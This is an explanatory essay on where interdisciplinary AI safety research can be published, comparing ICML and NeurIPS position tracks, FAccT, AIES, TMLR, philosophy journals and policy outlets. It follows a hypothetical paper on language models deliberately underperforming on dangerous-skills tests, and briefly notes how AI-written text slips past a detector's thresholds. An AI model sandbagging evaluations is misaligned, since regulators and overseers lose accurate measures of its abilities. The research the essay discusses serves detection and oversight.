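Before the new review arrangements could begin, the chairs had to deal with submissions that looked as though a language model had written them. The position track had a stricter rule than the main track. Authors could use AI tools in their research, but people had to write the paper, using AI only for copy-editing or similar minor work. The chairs argued that AI-generated prose is often slick but can drift away from what the authors meant, and that reviewers then have to do the work of checking it.

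The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, the detector that Elazar and Antoniak used on arXiv papers. NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2 per cent, received the maximum score of 100 per cent. Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags any window above 0.75. The score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can receive the maximum even if AI didn't write every word, because a flagged window can contain both human and AI-generated text.

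To allow for this, the chairs repeated the analysis with smaller windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90 per cent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. Smaller windows also make the detector miss more AI-generated text. When the chairs tested it on ten position papers they had generated with ChatGPT, all ten scored at least 70 per cent, but only seven scored 90 or more. The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence.

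| Pangram score | Additional evidence | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Desk rejection |
| 80% or more | An author with several solo papers, at least one above this score, or with another desk rejection | 79 | Desk rejection |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Desk rejection |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors prove compliance |

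In total, the chairs desk-rejected 178 papers (18.4 per cent), ordinarily with no appeal, and requested evidence on another 123 by 15 June. The thresholds were lenient in one respect, since about 600 papers (62.3 per cent of submissions) scored at least 50 per cent on the smaller windows, and roughly half of those were neither rejected nor queried.

The number of innocent authors among the 178 depends on two error rates. The first is how often Pangram, the detector, flags text that people wrote without AI. The chairs cite audits by the company and by outsiders that put this rate below 0.1 per cent, or about one paper in 969. They also tested 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, held before ChatGPT existed. None scored as high as 50 per cent. Elazar and Antoniak also found no false alarms when they checked older papers.

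If the true error rate is $q$, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ texts is

$$(1-q)^n$$

An error rate of 1.9 per cent would still produce no false alarms in 159 papers about one time in twenty. The FAccT test alone therefore can't rule out a rate that high, which would mean around 18 errors in a batch of 969 papers. Together with the other evidence, though, the test makes large numbers of false alarms on purely human writing unlikely.

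The second rate is how often Pangram flags papers whose authors used AI only as the rules allowed. Papers from 2022 can't be used to estimate it. The chairs took ten 100-word passages from FAccT papers and had a language model edit or rewrite them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permissible edits, and it never flagged a passage in which AI had completed 20 per cent or less of the text. But with only ten passages, Pangram would flag none of them one time in twenty even if its error rate were as high as 26 per cent. The chairs acknowledge that the sample is small. They also class some common practices as borderline, including heavy line editing and translation, though an author who drafts in Portuguese and has a model translate the text may have done all the thinking herself.

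Under the third row of the table, an author who declares that she used no AI faces rejection at a score of 50 per cent, with no ordinary right of appeal, while one who admits to some AI copy-editing is safe below 80 per cent. The chairs evidently read a high score combined with a denial as a sign of dishonesty. That is reasonable if false alarms are as rare as they believe, but when the detector is wrong, the rule treats an author who truthfully denied using AI more harshly than one who admitted using it.

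Authors who could appeal had to produce an online version history, identify the drafts before and after AI edits, and show that the edits had added no new substance. This might be difficult for the deception-audit team, whose three members could have written their sections in different programs before pasting them together. Under the second row, one member's conduct could also affect the others. At a score of 85 per cent, the team would normally get a chance to explain, but they would lose it if the policy analyst had another paper desk-rejected. However, a model could write the entire audit section without attracting attention, because a tenth of the paper is far below every threshold.

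### Safety papers that ICML accepted

ICML's position track has published several papers close to AI safety. The computer science bibliography dblp lists at least two policy papers from the track among the 2025 oral presentations (*42nd ICML 2025*, 2025), a format ICML gives to only a small share of its papers. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty argue that AI safety should prioritise the future of work, and Appel discusses what regulators of generative AI can learn from social media.

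The 2025 track also included a paper on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence over economies, governments and culture as AI systems replace the human work these institutions depend on. Like Ngo and colleagues' paper, it extrapolates from present trends to a future that nobody can observe. The 2025 criteria required authors to support their position with clear reasoning, with evidence "where appropriate", and to answer an opposing view, which in this case might be that voters and governments would notice the loss and resist it. ICML could therefore publish such a paper without experimental proof of the danger, the lack of which had reportedly been the obstacle in 2023. Acceptance does not mean that the reviewers believed the prediction.

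The paper by Jha, Svarc and Bagiński on competing meanings of "AI alignment" appeared as a poster in the 2026 track, according to ICML's *2026 position papers*. It fits that year's rules well because it supports its position mainly with conceptual argument, answers an opposing view, and recommends steps for researchers and venues. The position is also falsifiable in a loose sense, since someone could show that the supposed conflicts between ideals of alignment rarely occur in practice. A main-track reviewer looking for a new method or result would have had much less to evaluate.

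Another 2026 paper on the same ICML list contains a good deal of new technical work. It criticises forecasts based on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that growth has already passed its fastest point, which METR had put far in the future. It also proposes a new model of AI progress and proves a result about it. The stated purpose of this analysis is to show how fragile existing forecasts are, rather than to produce a rigorous new one. The paper then calls for better methods of evaluating forecasts in general, which readers can support even if they think the new curve is wrong.

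### Fitting an experiment into a position paper

Position papers can evidently include new experiments, since NeurIPS names experimental evidence as one acceptable kind of support. A paper's fit for the track depends on whether the experiment supports a broader recommendation or is itself what the authors want people to adopt. As written, the deception-audit paper comes uncomfortably close to advertising its own test, and ICML warns against papers whose position amounts to "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm".

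The authors could change this by defending a different claim. The title is a good place to start, since both conferences want it to state the position.

| Possible title | Likely reception in a position track |
|---|---|
| Measuring Deliberate Underperformance in Language Models | Poor, because it states no position |
| Regulators Should Adopt the Three-Condition Test | Risky, because it promotes the authors' own method |
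| Regulators Should Not Take Low Scores on Dangerous-Skills Tests at Face Value | Good, with the experiment as evidence and the test as one possible remedy |
| Deception in AI Should Be Defined by Its Causes | Plausible, if the authors show why machine learning researchers should care |

The third version has the best chance. Its claim would still hold if somebody invented a better test next year, and critics could dispute it without rerunning the experiment, for example by arguing that the extra audits would cost too much for the risk they reduce. The 250-word statement for NeurIPS could explain that the paper reports an experiment only to show that the problem is real, and is mainly about what regulators should do. Chairs might still disagree, since the drop from 70 solved exercises to 45 would make a respectable main-track paper by itself.

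Recasting the paper this way leaves less room for the experiment. An ICML position paper has eight pages, and once the authors have added opposing views and a call to action, the experiment might get one or two. The exact prompts would go into an appendix. If the third prompt contained an accidental hint, as in the earlier example, reviewers judging an argument about regulation would be less likely to find it.

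The team could instead publish the experiment first and cite it in the position paper. The 2026 schedule left just enough time for this. ICML was due to announce its main-track decisions on 30 April, and NeurIPS set position-track deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. A team with its position paper ready could have cited an accepted experiment as the technical basis that NeurIPS requires. The position paper's novelty would then have had to come entirely from the definition and the audit rule.

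## Conferences and tracks that take papers from several disciplines

The deception-audit team could avoid recasting its paper for a position track by submitting it to a conference that publishes papers from law, philosophy and computer science together. The two largest such conferences in AI ethics are FAccT (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society). The Association for Computing Machinery runs FAccT and co-sponsors AIES with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

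### What FAccT and AIES look for

FAccT's latest call is for its 2027 conference, with papers due on 3 November 2026. AIES's latest call, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), is for a meeting in October 2026. The acceptance figures below are from each conference's organisers.

| | FAccT | AIES |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Submitting authors must volunteer; reviewers need experience in their main discipline | People whom colleagues nominate, or who nominate themselves |
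| Choice of discipline | One or more of six "focus areas" | One or more submission areas |
| Novelty | Can come from combining known research or moving ideas between disciplines | No definition in the call |
| Archival | Authors choose | Authors choose |
| Length | 14 single-column pages | 10 double-column pages |
| Accepted | 325 of 985 in 2026 (33%) | 238 of 748 in 2025 (32%) |

FAccT's 985 submissions include 52 that the chairs desk-rejected, while AIES's 748 include only papers sent to reviewers. FAccT accepted 34.8 per cent of its submissions, excluding the desk rejections.

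On its 2025 review form, FAccT told reviewers that a paper can be original if it "combines well-known research in new ways" or brings a method or perspective from one discipline to another. Only the primary contribution has to be original. This would help the deception-audit paper if three specialists each called their own part familiar, because reviewers can count the connections between the parts as original. Under "Significance", reviewers consider whether the results are useful to practitioners, policy makers or academics, so the audit rule counts there too.

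The overall score is less helpful. A 6 out of 7 means a respected venue in the reviewer's own field would accept the paper. A philosopher who took this literally might hesitate to give a 6 to a paper that attaches several pages on deception to a hacking experiment, because few philosophy journals would publish it. The form tells reviewers that FAccT papers differ in style and that several kinds of contribution are valid, but the philosopher still has to decide which standard to use.

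AIES's call comes closest to describing novelty when it invites experts who want to "break new ground in their own fields by engaging with AI", but this is addressed to newcomers and may not affect how reviewers score papers. The *Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025) gives a better idea of what the conference accepts, including an argument that the term "agent" needs redefining, an interpretation of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, and a new reinforcement learning method for legal chatbots. The paper on "agent" is encouraging for a team that wants to redefine "deception".

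FAccT's scope could exclude some safety research. The conference lists red teaming and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among its topics, but excludes work that is "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" or doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing. The deception-audit paper should qualify, since it tests an existing model and proposes a rule for regulators. Ngo and colleagues' paper on the goals of future systems would be less likely to qualify. AIES lists control and alignment among its topics and has no such exclusion, though it especially encourages work grounded in real deployments and institutions.

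Both conferences have a non-archival option, which keeps a paper out of the proceedings so that its authors can publish it in a journal later. FAccT prints only an abstract of a non-archival paper. Authors must choose the option when they register and can't change it later, and FAccT (2026) does not tell reviewers which option they chose. AIES prints a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper. It also accepts papers already under review at a journal if the authors choose the non-archival option. The philosopher could therefore present the work at AIES without giving up a journal article, provided the journal agrees.

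Few authors use this option at FAccT, where only 11 of the 218 papers accepted in 2025 appeared as abstracts alone (FAccT, 2025). Perhaps people who need journal articles rarely submit to FAccT, or perhaps they are content with a conference paper.

### How a paper gets legal and technical reviewers

Suppose the team submits to FAccT and wants reviewers for both the experiment and the legal side of the audit rule. It registers a title and abstract and selects its focus areas. "Evaluations and evaluation practices" covers audits of models and new ways of measuring them, and "Law and policy" covers proposals for regulation. For the definition of deception, the team could add "Normative foundations and implications", which includes moral philosophy.

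In 2025, reviewers chose their own focus areas and could then bid on any paper that shared at least one (FAccT, 2024). A legal scholar who chose "Law and policy" would therefore have seen the paper's abstract among those she could bid on, whereas at NeurIPS she would have to find it among thousands of mostly technical papers.

In the 2025 system, more than half of the submitted papers used the "Evaluations" tag, so the tag did little to help the organisers choose reviewers. For 2026, FAccT (2025) asked authors to choose a primary and a secondary area. Matching that year also used reviewers' publications, as well as areas and bids. For 2027, FAccT again lets authors choose one or more areas, and according to its author guide, it will match reviewers using those areas, the abstract and bids. The team should therefore mention the legal question in the abstract, even if that question takes up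 only a page of the paper.

The paper normally gets three reviewers and an area chair. The author guide promises "appropriate expertise" but doesn't mention reserving a place for each focus area. A rough calculation shows why this matters. In 2026 FAccT accepted 115 papers with "Evaluations" as their primary area and 30 with "Law and policy". Suppose reviewers were divided between the two areas in the same proportion, and FAccT picked three of them at random. The chance of getting nobody from law and policy would be

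$$\left(\frac{115}{115+30}\right)^3 \approx 0.50$$

or about one in two. FAccT doesn't pick at random, and a keen bid from a legal scholar would improve the odds. But tagging a paper with two areas doesn't guarantee reviewers from both.

In its guide for the 2025 conference, FAccT (2024) told area chairs that they could adjust the initial reviewer assignments. A chair who noticed three machine learning researchers on the deception-audit paper could replace one with a lawyer. FAccT also asks area chairs to help recruit reviewers from their own fields, and the program chairs set targets for how many reviewers each discipline needs.

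These targets are hard to meet. The number of FAccT reviewers fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, while submissions rose by 21 per cent. According to FAccT (2026), some reviewers and area chairs stopped responding partway through, and the program chairs had to reassign their papers in a hurry. AIES recruited more successfully. Its committee grew from 219 people in 2024 to 690 in 2025, while the number of papers grew by 60 per cent. Neither conference reports how many of its reviewers are lawyers or philosophers.

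### How the chair reconciles their reports

Suppose the team gets two technical reviewers and a legal scholar. The technical reviewers like the experiment but want a fourth condition with no sign of testing. The legal scholar recommends rejection because the audit rule assumes that regulators can demand access to an unreleased model, and she doubts that any regulator has that power.

Under the 2027 process, the reviewers discuss the paper before the authors see any feedback. FAccT intends this discussion to let reviewers "integrate their diverse expertise". The technical reviewers may not have noticed the legal problem, and the legal scholar may not realise that the experiment would be worth publishing even if the rule failed. The area chair then recommends acceptance, a minor or major revision, or rejection, and writes a meta-review that explains the decision and ranks the changes the authors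 need to make.

FAccT (2025) compares area chairs to a journal's acting editors and allows them to overrule reviewers. It says an area chair who does so should seek additional reviewers, read the paper closely, write a review, discuss the disagreement and make an extremely strong case to the program chairs. In this example, the obvious extra reviewer is a second legal scholar. If she says that regulators could get access through a contract with the developer, the first scholar's objection becomes a request for revision.

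The program chairs then check the recommendations for consistency. In 2025, they found no clear consensus on 150 papers, and at least one chair examined the reviews, the authors' reply and the discussion for each. The chairs came from computer science, philosophy and law, so a dispute between a lawyer and an engineer could reach someone with legal training. When the whole review team agreed, the chairs followed its recommendation, so a paper whose three technical reviewers all missed a legal problem would not have received this extra check.

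If the decision is to revise, the team has from 22 December to 28 January to make changes and can use one extra page. It could add the fourth condition and limit the audit rule to developers that have agreed to outside testing. The same reviewers then read the new version. At NeurIPS and ICML, the team could only promise to make these changes.

FAccT introduced a revision stage in 2026. It accepted 109 papers in the first round and asked for revisions to 304, of which it eventually accepted 216, or 71 per cent. About two-thirds of accepted papers had gone through revision. The chairs believe that many papers improved significantly, but nobody has independently compared the papers before and after revision. The acceptance rate also rose that year, from 26.8 to 33 per cent, which could reflect better papers, more lenient decisions or both.

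The chairs also warn that revisions can make a paper worse. Authors sometimes made every change the reviewers wanted and ended up with a less coherent paper, and FAccT rejected some of these papers. Interdisciplinary papers seem especially vulnerable to this. A legal scholar might ask for a survey of regulators' powers, a philosopher for replies to three rival definitions, and the technical reviewers for another experiment, all to fit on one extra page. A good area chair would tell the team which requests to ignore.

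Another change FAccT is making for 2027 could hurt papers that reviewers misunderstand. In 2026, authors had three days to answer the reviews before the first decision. In 2027, they submit their reply with the revised paper, so authors rejected in the first round can't reply. FAccT also doesn't allow appeals. If a reviewer confuses deception with lying, the area chair or another reviewer has to catch the mistake.

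### Disciplinary balance in FAccT's papers

A careful review process could still produce a programme dominated by one discipline. Laufer and colleagues examined FAccT's early output in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), partly in response to complaints within its community that the conference concentrated on a few narrow topics, such as mathematical definitions of fairness, and neglected pressing problems such as AI governance.

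FAccT's figures for 2026 give a more recent picture. They show the primary focus area of each accepted paper.

| Primary focus area | Accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

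The conference publishes much more than mathematical work on fairness. Only a tenth of the papers fall under "System development and deployment", the category that best fits new algorithms. Law and philosophy still make up small shares, but governance research may account for more than the reported 9 per cent, since an audit of a hiring system could be filed under "Evaluations".

The areas describe topics, so a paper listed under law may have been written entirely by computer scientists. The table also can't show whether reviewers favour some disciplines over others, because FAccT doesn't break down submissions by primary area. The 30 accepted law papers would be half of 60 submissions but only a fifth of 150.

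### Whether safety and ethics research meet

FAccT and AIES developed around AI ethics, so a safety team may not find its readers there. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared AI ethics and AI safety using 3,550 papers.

The researchers collected 1,770 ethics papers from the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018, excluding talk and workshop proposals. They could not do the same for safety because they knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it. Instead, they added 1,397 papers from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers to the 383 in their earlier review. They used previous surveys to choose these sources, and left out papers that did not focus on safety or that covered only one application, such as electrical grids. The collection ends on 9 July 2025.

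They worked only from titles and abstracts. Software found words that tended to occur together and grouped similar papers, which gave them an overview of each field. They used this overview to develop categories for the risks and remedies the papers discussed, then coded the papers by hand.

They found that ethics research has long dealt with injustice and harms that AI already causes, while safety research has mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's growing capabilities. Both fields address transparency, reproducibility and the inadequacy of current governance. The deception-audit paper falls within this overlap because it concerns whether regulators can trust a developer's test results.

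This overlap in subject matter doesn't show that the two groups read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller, whom Jha and colleagues cite, found that over 80 per cent of the collaborations they examined stayed within one community, which suggests that the two groups seldom write papers together. Shared words may also be misleading, since a safety researcher may use "transparency" to mean seeing inside a model, while an ethics researcher may use it to mean telling people that a model made a decision about them. Reading the abstracts by hand should catch some of these cases, but an abstract doesn't always explain its terms.

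How Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the collection also limits the comparison. They classed papers as ethics because of where they appeared, and added most of the safety papers because of who produced them. The deception-audit paper would enter the ethics collection if FAccT published it, but could enter the safety collection if one of the 35 organisations posted it on its website. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their choice of sources may have introduced bias. They also excluded blog posts and did not cover ethics papers in other venues, such as law and philosophy journals, where the two fields could be closer together or further apart.

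The study cannot show how reviewers treat safety papers, because it includes no rejected submissions or reviews. If alignment research is rare at FAccT, reviewers may be rejecting it, authors may not be submitting it, or the ban on purely hypothetical concerns may be discouraging authors. The team would need different evidence to know whether its paper would be reviewed fairly.

Sharing a conference may not bring the fields together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups attend the same events but talk past each other, or divide up a project so neatly that nobody considers how the parts interact. They don't measure how common this is. Reviewers from different fields could likewise each judge only the part of a paper they know.

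### Venues closer to AI safety

Other venues are closer to the team's subject. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body, holds a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association as an existing effort to connect the two fields. AAAI has a special track on AI alignment at its main conference. It publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings, so the team could not publish the same paper in a journal afterwards.

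A conference or track that covers a paper's subject may not have reviewers from every discipline the paper needs. People who review for an alignment track probably know about models that underperform on purpose, but they could all be machine learning researchers. A conference on safety and ethics may attract more philosophers and policy analysts, who may not be able to check the hacking experiment. Before submitting to either, the team should find out whether it can list the disciplines its reviewers should come from and whether the organisers use that list to choose them.

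Workshops on technical AI governance may offer the best audience for the three-condition audit. Technical governance is research on tools that make rules for AI workable, such as model tests and ways to verify a developer's claims, and the audit is one of these tools. At a workshop, the team could meet people who build such tests and people who might have to enforce them. Someone could point out that the audit's five-point limit is too strict for a test with only 100 exercises, where scores would often differ by more than that through chance alone. The team could then fix the problem before sending the paper to a conference.

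Most workshops don't formally publish papers, and many review them only lightly, mainly to check that they suit the event. A workshop paper may therefore count for little when a philosopher applies for a job. It may also fail to meet arXiv's rule on computer science position papers. When arXiv announced the rule, it said that workshop review is generally not rigorous enough to count as proof of acceptance.

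## Journals in machine learning, philosophy and policy

If the deception-audit team wants a formal publication without a conference deadline, it could try a machine learning journal, a philosophy journal or one of several policy outlets, but it would need to write a different paper for each.

### Claims and evidence at TMLR

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which opened in 2022, publishes mostly conference-length papers, along with their reviews. It puts "technical correctness over subjective significance", partly to make room for topics that mainstream venues don't yet accept but that may matter later.

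TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* consist of two questions. The first is whether the paper's claims are "supported by accurate and convincing evidence". The second is whether "some individuals in TMLR's audience" would be interested in the findings, and whether the paper communicates them clearly. A reviewer who is unsure about interest should assume that some readers would be interested. The journal avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't new enough. The older Journal of Machine Learning Research still asks reviewers how a paper advances current understanding and "why the advance matters".

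Like FAccT's broad view of originality, this would help a paper whose parts each look familiar to a specialist. But the deception-audit team would have to be careful about what it claimed, because under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, reviewers can reject a paper that wrongly claims to be new or makes bold statements without rigorous support.

The paper's experiment and its audit rule would fare very differently under the evidence question. Suppose, for simplicity, that each hacking exercise is an independent trial. The standard error of the gap between 70 and 45 solved exercises is then

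$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8 points. The observed drop of 25 points is 3.7 times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But if a perfectly honest model solved 70 per cent of such exercises on average, the gap between two of its runs would have a standard error of 6.5 points. The audit rule allows only five, so it would often fail honest models.

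TMLR tells reviewers that authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by running more experiments or by claiming less. Here the team would need about 670 exercises per condition for five points to equal two standard errors. It could more easily present the threshold as a placeholder that still needs to be calibrated.

Reiter (2026), who edits Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics, writes in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that clarity has recently become more important at TMLR. He sees the change as largely a defence against papers written by language models. The emphasis on clarity could also count against a paper with a philosophical section that machine learning researchers find hard to follow, although TMLR says poor presentation should matter only if it materially prevents readers from understanding the work and its relevance.

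TMLR welcomes surveys that draw new connections, highlight trends or suggest new problems. Its list of suitable papers neither includes nor excludes position papers. The experiment fits easily because the list covers new ways of assessing how systems perform, but it would be hard to show that a version with only the definition and the audit rule had any "findings".

### Finding reviewers, and how long it takes

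Before picking at least three reviewers, an action editor, whose job resembles an area chair's, can reject a paper because TMLR has "insufficient reviewer expertise" to handle it. Rejecting the paper is more honest than sending a philosophical argument to three people who can't judge it, but it penalises authors for gaps in the journal's reviewer pool.

Editors can also use the journal's reviewing website to invite someone outside the pool by email to review a single paper, so an editor could ask a philosopher of language to check the definition. Anyone may volunteer to review a public submission, but TMLR tells editors to turn away volunteers whose profiles on the site are incomplete. Most philosophers have no reason to keep such a profile, so the editor would probably have to find a philosopher and invite them.

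Unusual papers also risk rejection before review. At Reiter's journal, an editor may reject a paper after looking at it for 10 to 15 minutes if acceptance seems very unlikely. Reiter thinks this kind of screening disadvantages interdisciplinary and radically different work more than incremental work, and says he has seen this with his own submissions. He tries to be tolerant of interdisciplinary papers that have no obvious alternative venue. This is one editor's experience, and screening at TMLR may differ.

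*2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 97 days from submission to decision for papers of up to 12 pages and 113 days for longer ones, compared with 126 days for NeurIPS in 2024. TMLR accepted 69 per cent of papers that year, or 51 per cent counting desk-rejected and withdrawn papers, which implies that these made up about a quarter of submissions. These acceptance rates are about twice those of the big conferences. TMLR has no quota to meet, and authors can revise their paper repeatedly while they discuss it with reviewers.

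Robertson's *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, an outside analysis of public records, broadly agrees with the official figures. About 28 per cent of the 4,865 decisions it covers were rejections. The median wait from the third review to the decision was 45 days, compared with a target of 35 in TMLR's guidelines. Papers that waited longer were hardly more likely to be rejected.

### A broad safety paper that TMLR published

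*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) has 33 authors, drawn from both technical and policy research. They use "technical governance" to cover ways to enforce rules, as well as analysis that shows where intervention is needed or whether a proposed policy would achieve its aim. The paper explains why technical governance matters and classifies the field's open problems.

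Reuel and colleagues' list fits TMLR's criteria despite its breadth. They call it an "incomplete catalog", so a reviewer can't refute it by naming a missing problem. They address it to technical researchers and research funders, which meets the criterion about interested readers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026), a later TMLR paper, uses a similar format to present 16 technical challenges in making models safe when anyone can download them.

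Neither paper is a close precedent for the deception-audit paper. A catalogue of problems can be useful even if one entry is weak, but the audit rule depends on both the experiment and the definition. Reuel and colleagues also don't ask reviewers to settle a philosophical dispute about what a word means.

Because the paper has so many authors, they included a note on the first page explaining that, except for Reuel and Bucknall, being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every aspect of it. TMLR's current rules require every author to take full responsibility for all the content. The note and the rule are compatible if taking responsibility means answering for errors rather than agreeing with every opinion. The policy analyst in the example could then disagree with the philosopher about deception but would still be responsible for a mistake in the code.

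Reuel and colleagues posted their preprint in arXiv's Computers and Society section in July 2024, and TMLR published the paper in April 2025. If they submitted the preprint today and a moderator classed it as a review article, arXiv would require proof of acceptance before posting it, so readers might have to wait nine months longer.

### From TMLR to a NeurIPS poster

Authors who choose TMLR can still present their work at a large conference. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML run a joint track for journal papers, whose rules Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray set out in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*. For the 2026 conferences, a TMLR paper must have been published since the start of 2025 and hold one of three certifications from the journal. It also can't extend an earlier conference paper by the same authors. The authors then ask one of the conferences for a place, usually to present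 a poster. Nobody reviews the paper again, and each conference accepts every eligible request until it has 150. The paper stays out of the conference proceedings, so its only formal publication is in TMLR.

NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 journal papers for its December 2026 meeting, of which 64 come from TMLR, 16 from the Journal of Machine Learning Research and 8 from the Annals of Statistics. The year before, NeurIPS (2025) featured 34, none of them from TMLR.

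The certification brings back some of the judgement that TMLR keeps out of its acceptance decisions. For most papers, reviewers and the action editor must judge the work appropriate for the track. The other two certifications, "Featured" and "Outstanding", are for especially strong papers. A reviewer could accept that the deception-audit paper was correct and interesting to somebody, but still doubt that it belonged at NeurIPS.

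Judging by their titles, nearly all 64 papers are technical. The clearest exception is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. It shows that a governance paper can be certified when it is built around a measurement, as the deception-audit paper is. The list leaves out certified papers whose authors never asked for a place, so it can't show whether reviewers certify governance papers less often.

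### Review at philosophy journals

Philosophers were publishing on AI risk long before ICML had a position paper track. LessWrong Wiki's *AI safety venues*, an old list of journals, includes *The Superintelligent Will* in Minds and Machines and a defence of the "orthogonality thesis" in Analysis and Metaphysics. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The list also includes a survey of responses to catastrophic risk in Physica Scripta, a physics journal, which suggests that authors had to look widely for somewhere to publish. It includes only published papers, so it doesn't show how many journals rejected such work.

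Philosophy journals generally use double- or triple-anonymized review. The best-known ones often accept fewer than one paper in ten, and a first decision can take many months. Authors may submit to only one journal at a time. Suppose each journal takes five months and accepts 10 per cent of papers, and treat the decisions as independent. After three attempts and 15 months, the chance of success is

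$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$$

A strong paper has better odds than this, and useful reviews may improve it between submissions. But language models could change a lot in 15 months, so the experiment might look dated by the time a journal accepted the definition.

A themed collection can shorten the search. Philosophical Studies, a journal of analytic philosophy, has run one on AI safety, with Kirk-Giannini among its guest editors. Authors writing for such a collection don't have to persuade an editor that AI safety is a subject for philosophers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of the field would include all three parts of the deception-audit paper. But a paper can count as AI safety research without being the kind of philosophy that a philosophy journal publishes, and referees would still expect an original argument.

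They would also want to know what the definition is for. The philosopher could be describing what people ordinarily mean by "deceive", in which case a single convincing counterexample would seriously weaken her definition. Or she could be proposing a new, narrower meaning because auditors need one they can apply to behaviour. Some awkward cases then matter less, but she has to show that the new meaning serves auditors better than its rivals and still deserves to be called "deception". In the present draft she does some of each, since she calls the definition an account of deception but defends it by saying that auditors could easily use it. A referee might reply that temperature is easy to measure too, but that doesn't make it a good definition of illness.

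### What different policy outlets check

Policy writing reaches print through several kinds of outlet, and their checks differ so much that "published" tells an official very little.

A peer-reviewed policy journal works much like a philosophy journal, with an editor who sends the paper to outside experts. One such journal, Global Policy, published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, according to LessWrong Wiki. Behavioral Science & Policy has used both academic specialists and policy experts as reviewers. That combination would suit the audit rule, though neither kind of expert is likely to rerun the hacking exercises.

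The journal Science publishes commentaries of up to about 2,000 words in a section called Policy Forum. Its editors choose the pieces and can ask outside reviewers for advice, but they do not put them through the same process as the journal's research papers. A reader who knows only that a piece appeared in Science could easily overestimate how carefully it was checked. A commentary of this length has no room to report an experiment properly, so researchers would need to publish the experiment elsewhere and cite it.

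American law reviews are unusual because law students run most of them. The students select the articles, sometimes after consulting a professor, and check each footnote against its source. Authors can submit to many law reviews at once and use an offer from one to get a faster decision from a more prestigious one. A law review would give the team space to explain fully which regulators could demand access to an unreleased model. The student editors would probably catch a misquoted statute, but their training would not help them notice a hint hidden in the third prompt.

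Research institutes review their own reports. At RAND, for instance, the draft is assessed by people who did not work on the project, who may come from inside or outside the organisation. An institute can choose a machine learning researcher, a lawyer and a philosopher for the same report, and it can publish without waiting for a journal. However, the organisation that did the work also picks the reviewers and decides whether their objections have been met. Practice varies widely between institutes, so a reader should check who reviewed a report before relying on it.

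For the deception-audit paper, a peer-reviewed journal with a policy expert among its referees offers the best test of whether the rule would work. A law review is better if the main doubt is about legal powers. A Policy Forum piece would be best left until last, after the experiment and the legal case have each been checked more thoroughly elsewhere.

### Three versions of one paper

The table below is based on a hypothetical case in which the team sends the same draft to TMLR, a philosophy journal and a peer-reviewed policy journal, and each considers it fairly.

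| | Cut | Add | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLR | Most of the discussion of rival definitions | More exercises, more models and error estimates | The audit rule, as a tentative proposal |
| Philosophy journal | Most of the experimental procedure | The literature on lying and replies to counterexamples | The introduction, to begin with the argument for a causal definition |
| Policy journal | Prompts, statistics and most of the philosophy | Costs, legal powers and alternatives to the test | The findings, in terms a regulator can act on |

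Some of these requests conflict. TMLR reviewers would probably accept a one-paragraph working definition, but defending it philosophically takes many pages. Reviewers at the policy journal would want a firm recommendation, while those at TMLR would want it softened until the team had better evidence for the five-point limit. The team can't resolve this by writing confidently for officials and cautiously for engineers, because the evidence is the same. It could recommend that regulators start a trial of the test, which is a definite step but doesn't require anyone to accept the limit yet.

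The policy version would also need material the team doesn't have. If an audit delayed a model's release by a month, a referee would ask what the delay cost and whether inspecting the developer's internal records would work as well for less money. The referee might also ask what happens to a developer whose honest model fails the audit by chance.

### Splitting the paper between journals

The obvious answer to these conflicting requests is to write three papers. Specialists would then review each part in full, the philosopher could publish in a journal her department respects, and each author would need to answer only for work she understands.

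TMLR doesn't accept a paper that reuses text, figures or results from anything its authors have published, or have under review, at another peer-reviewed archival venue. If the policy paper presented the scores of 70, 45 and 68 as its own results, TMLR could reject the team's paper on the experiment. The team should therefore submit the experiment to TMLR first and cite that paper in the others.

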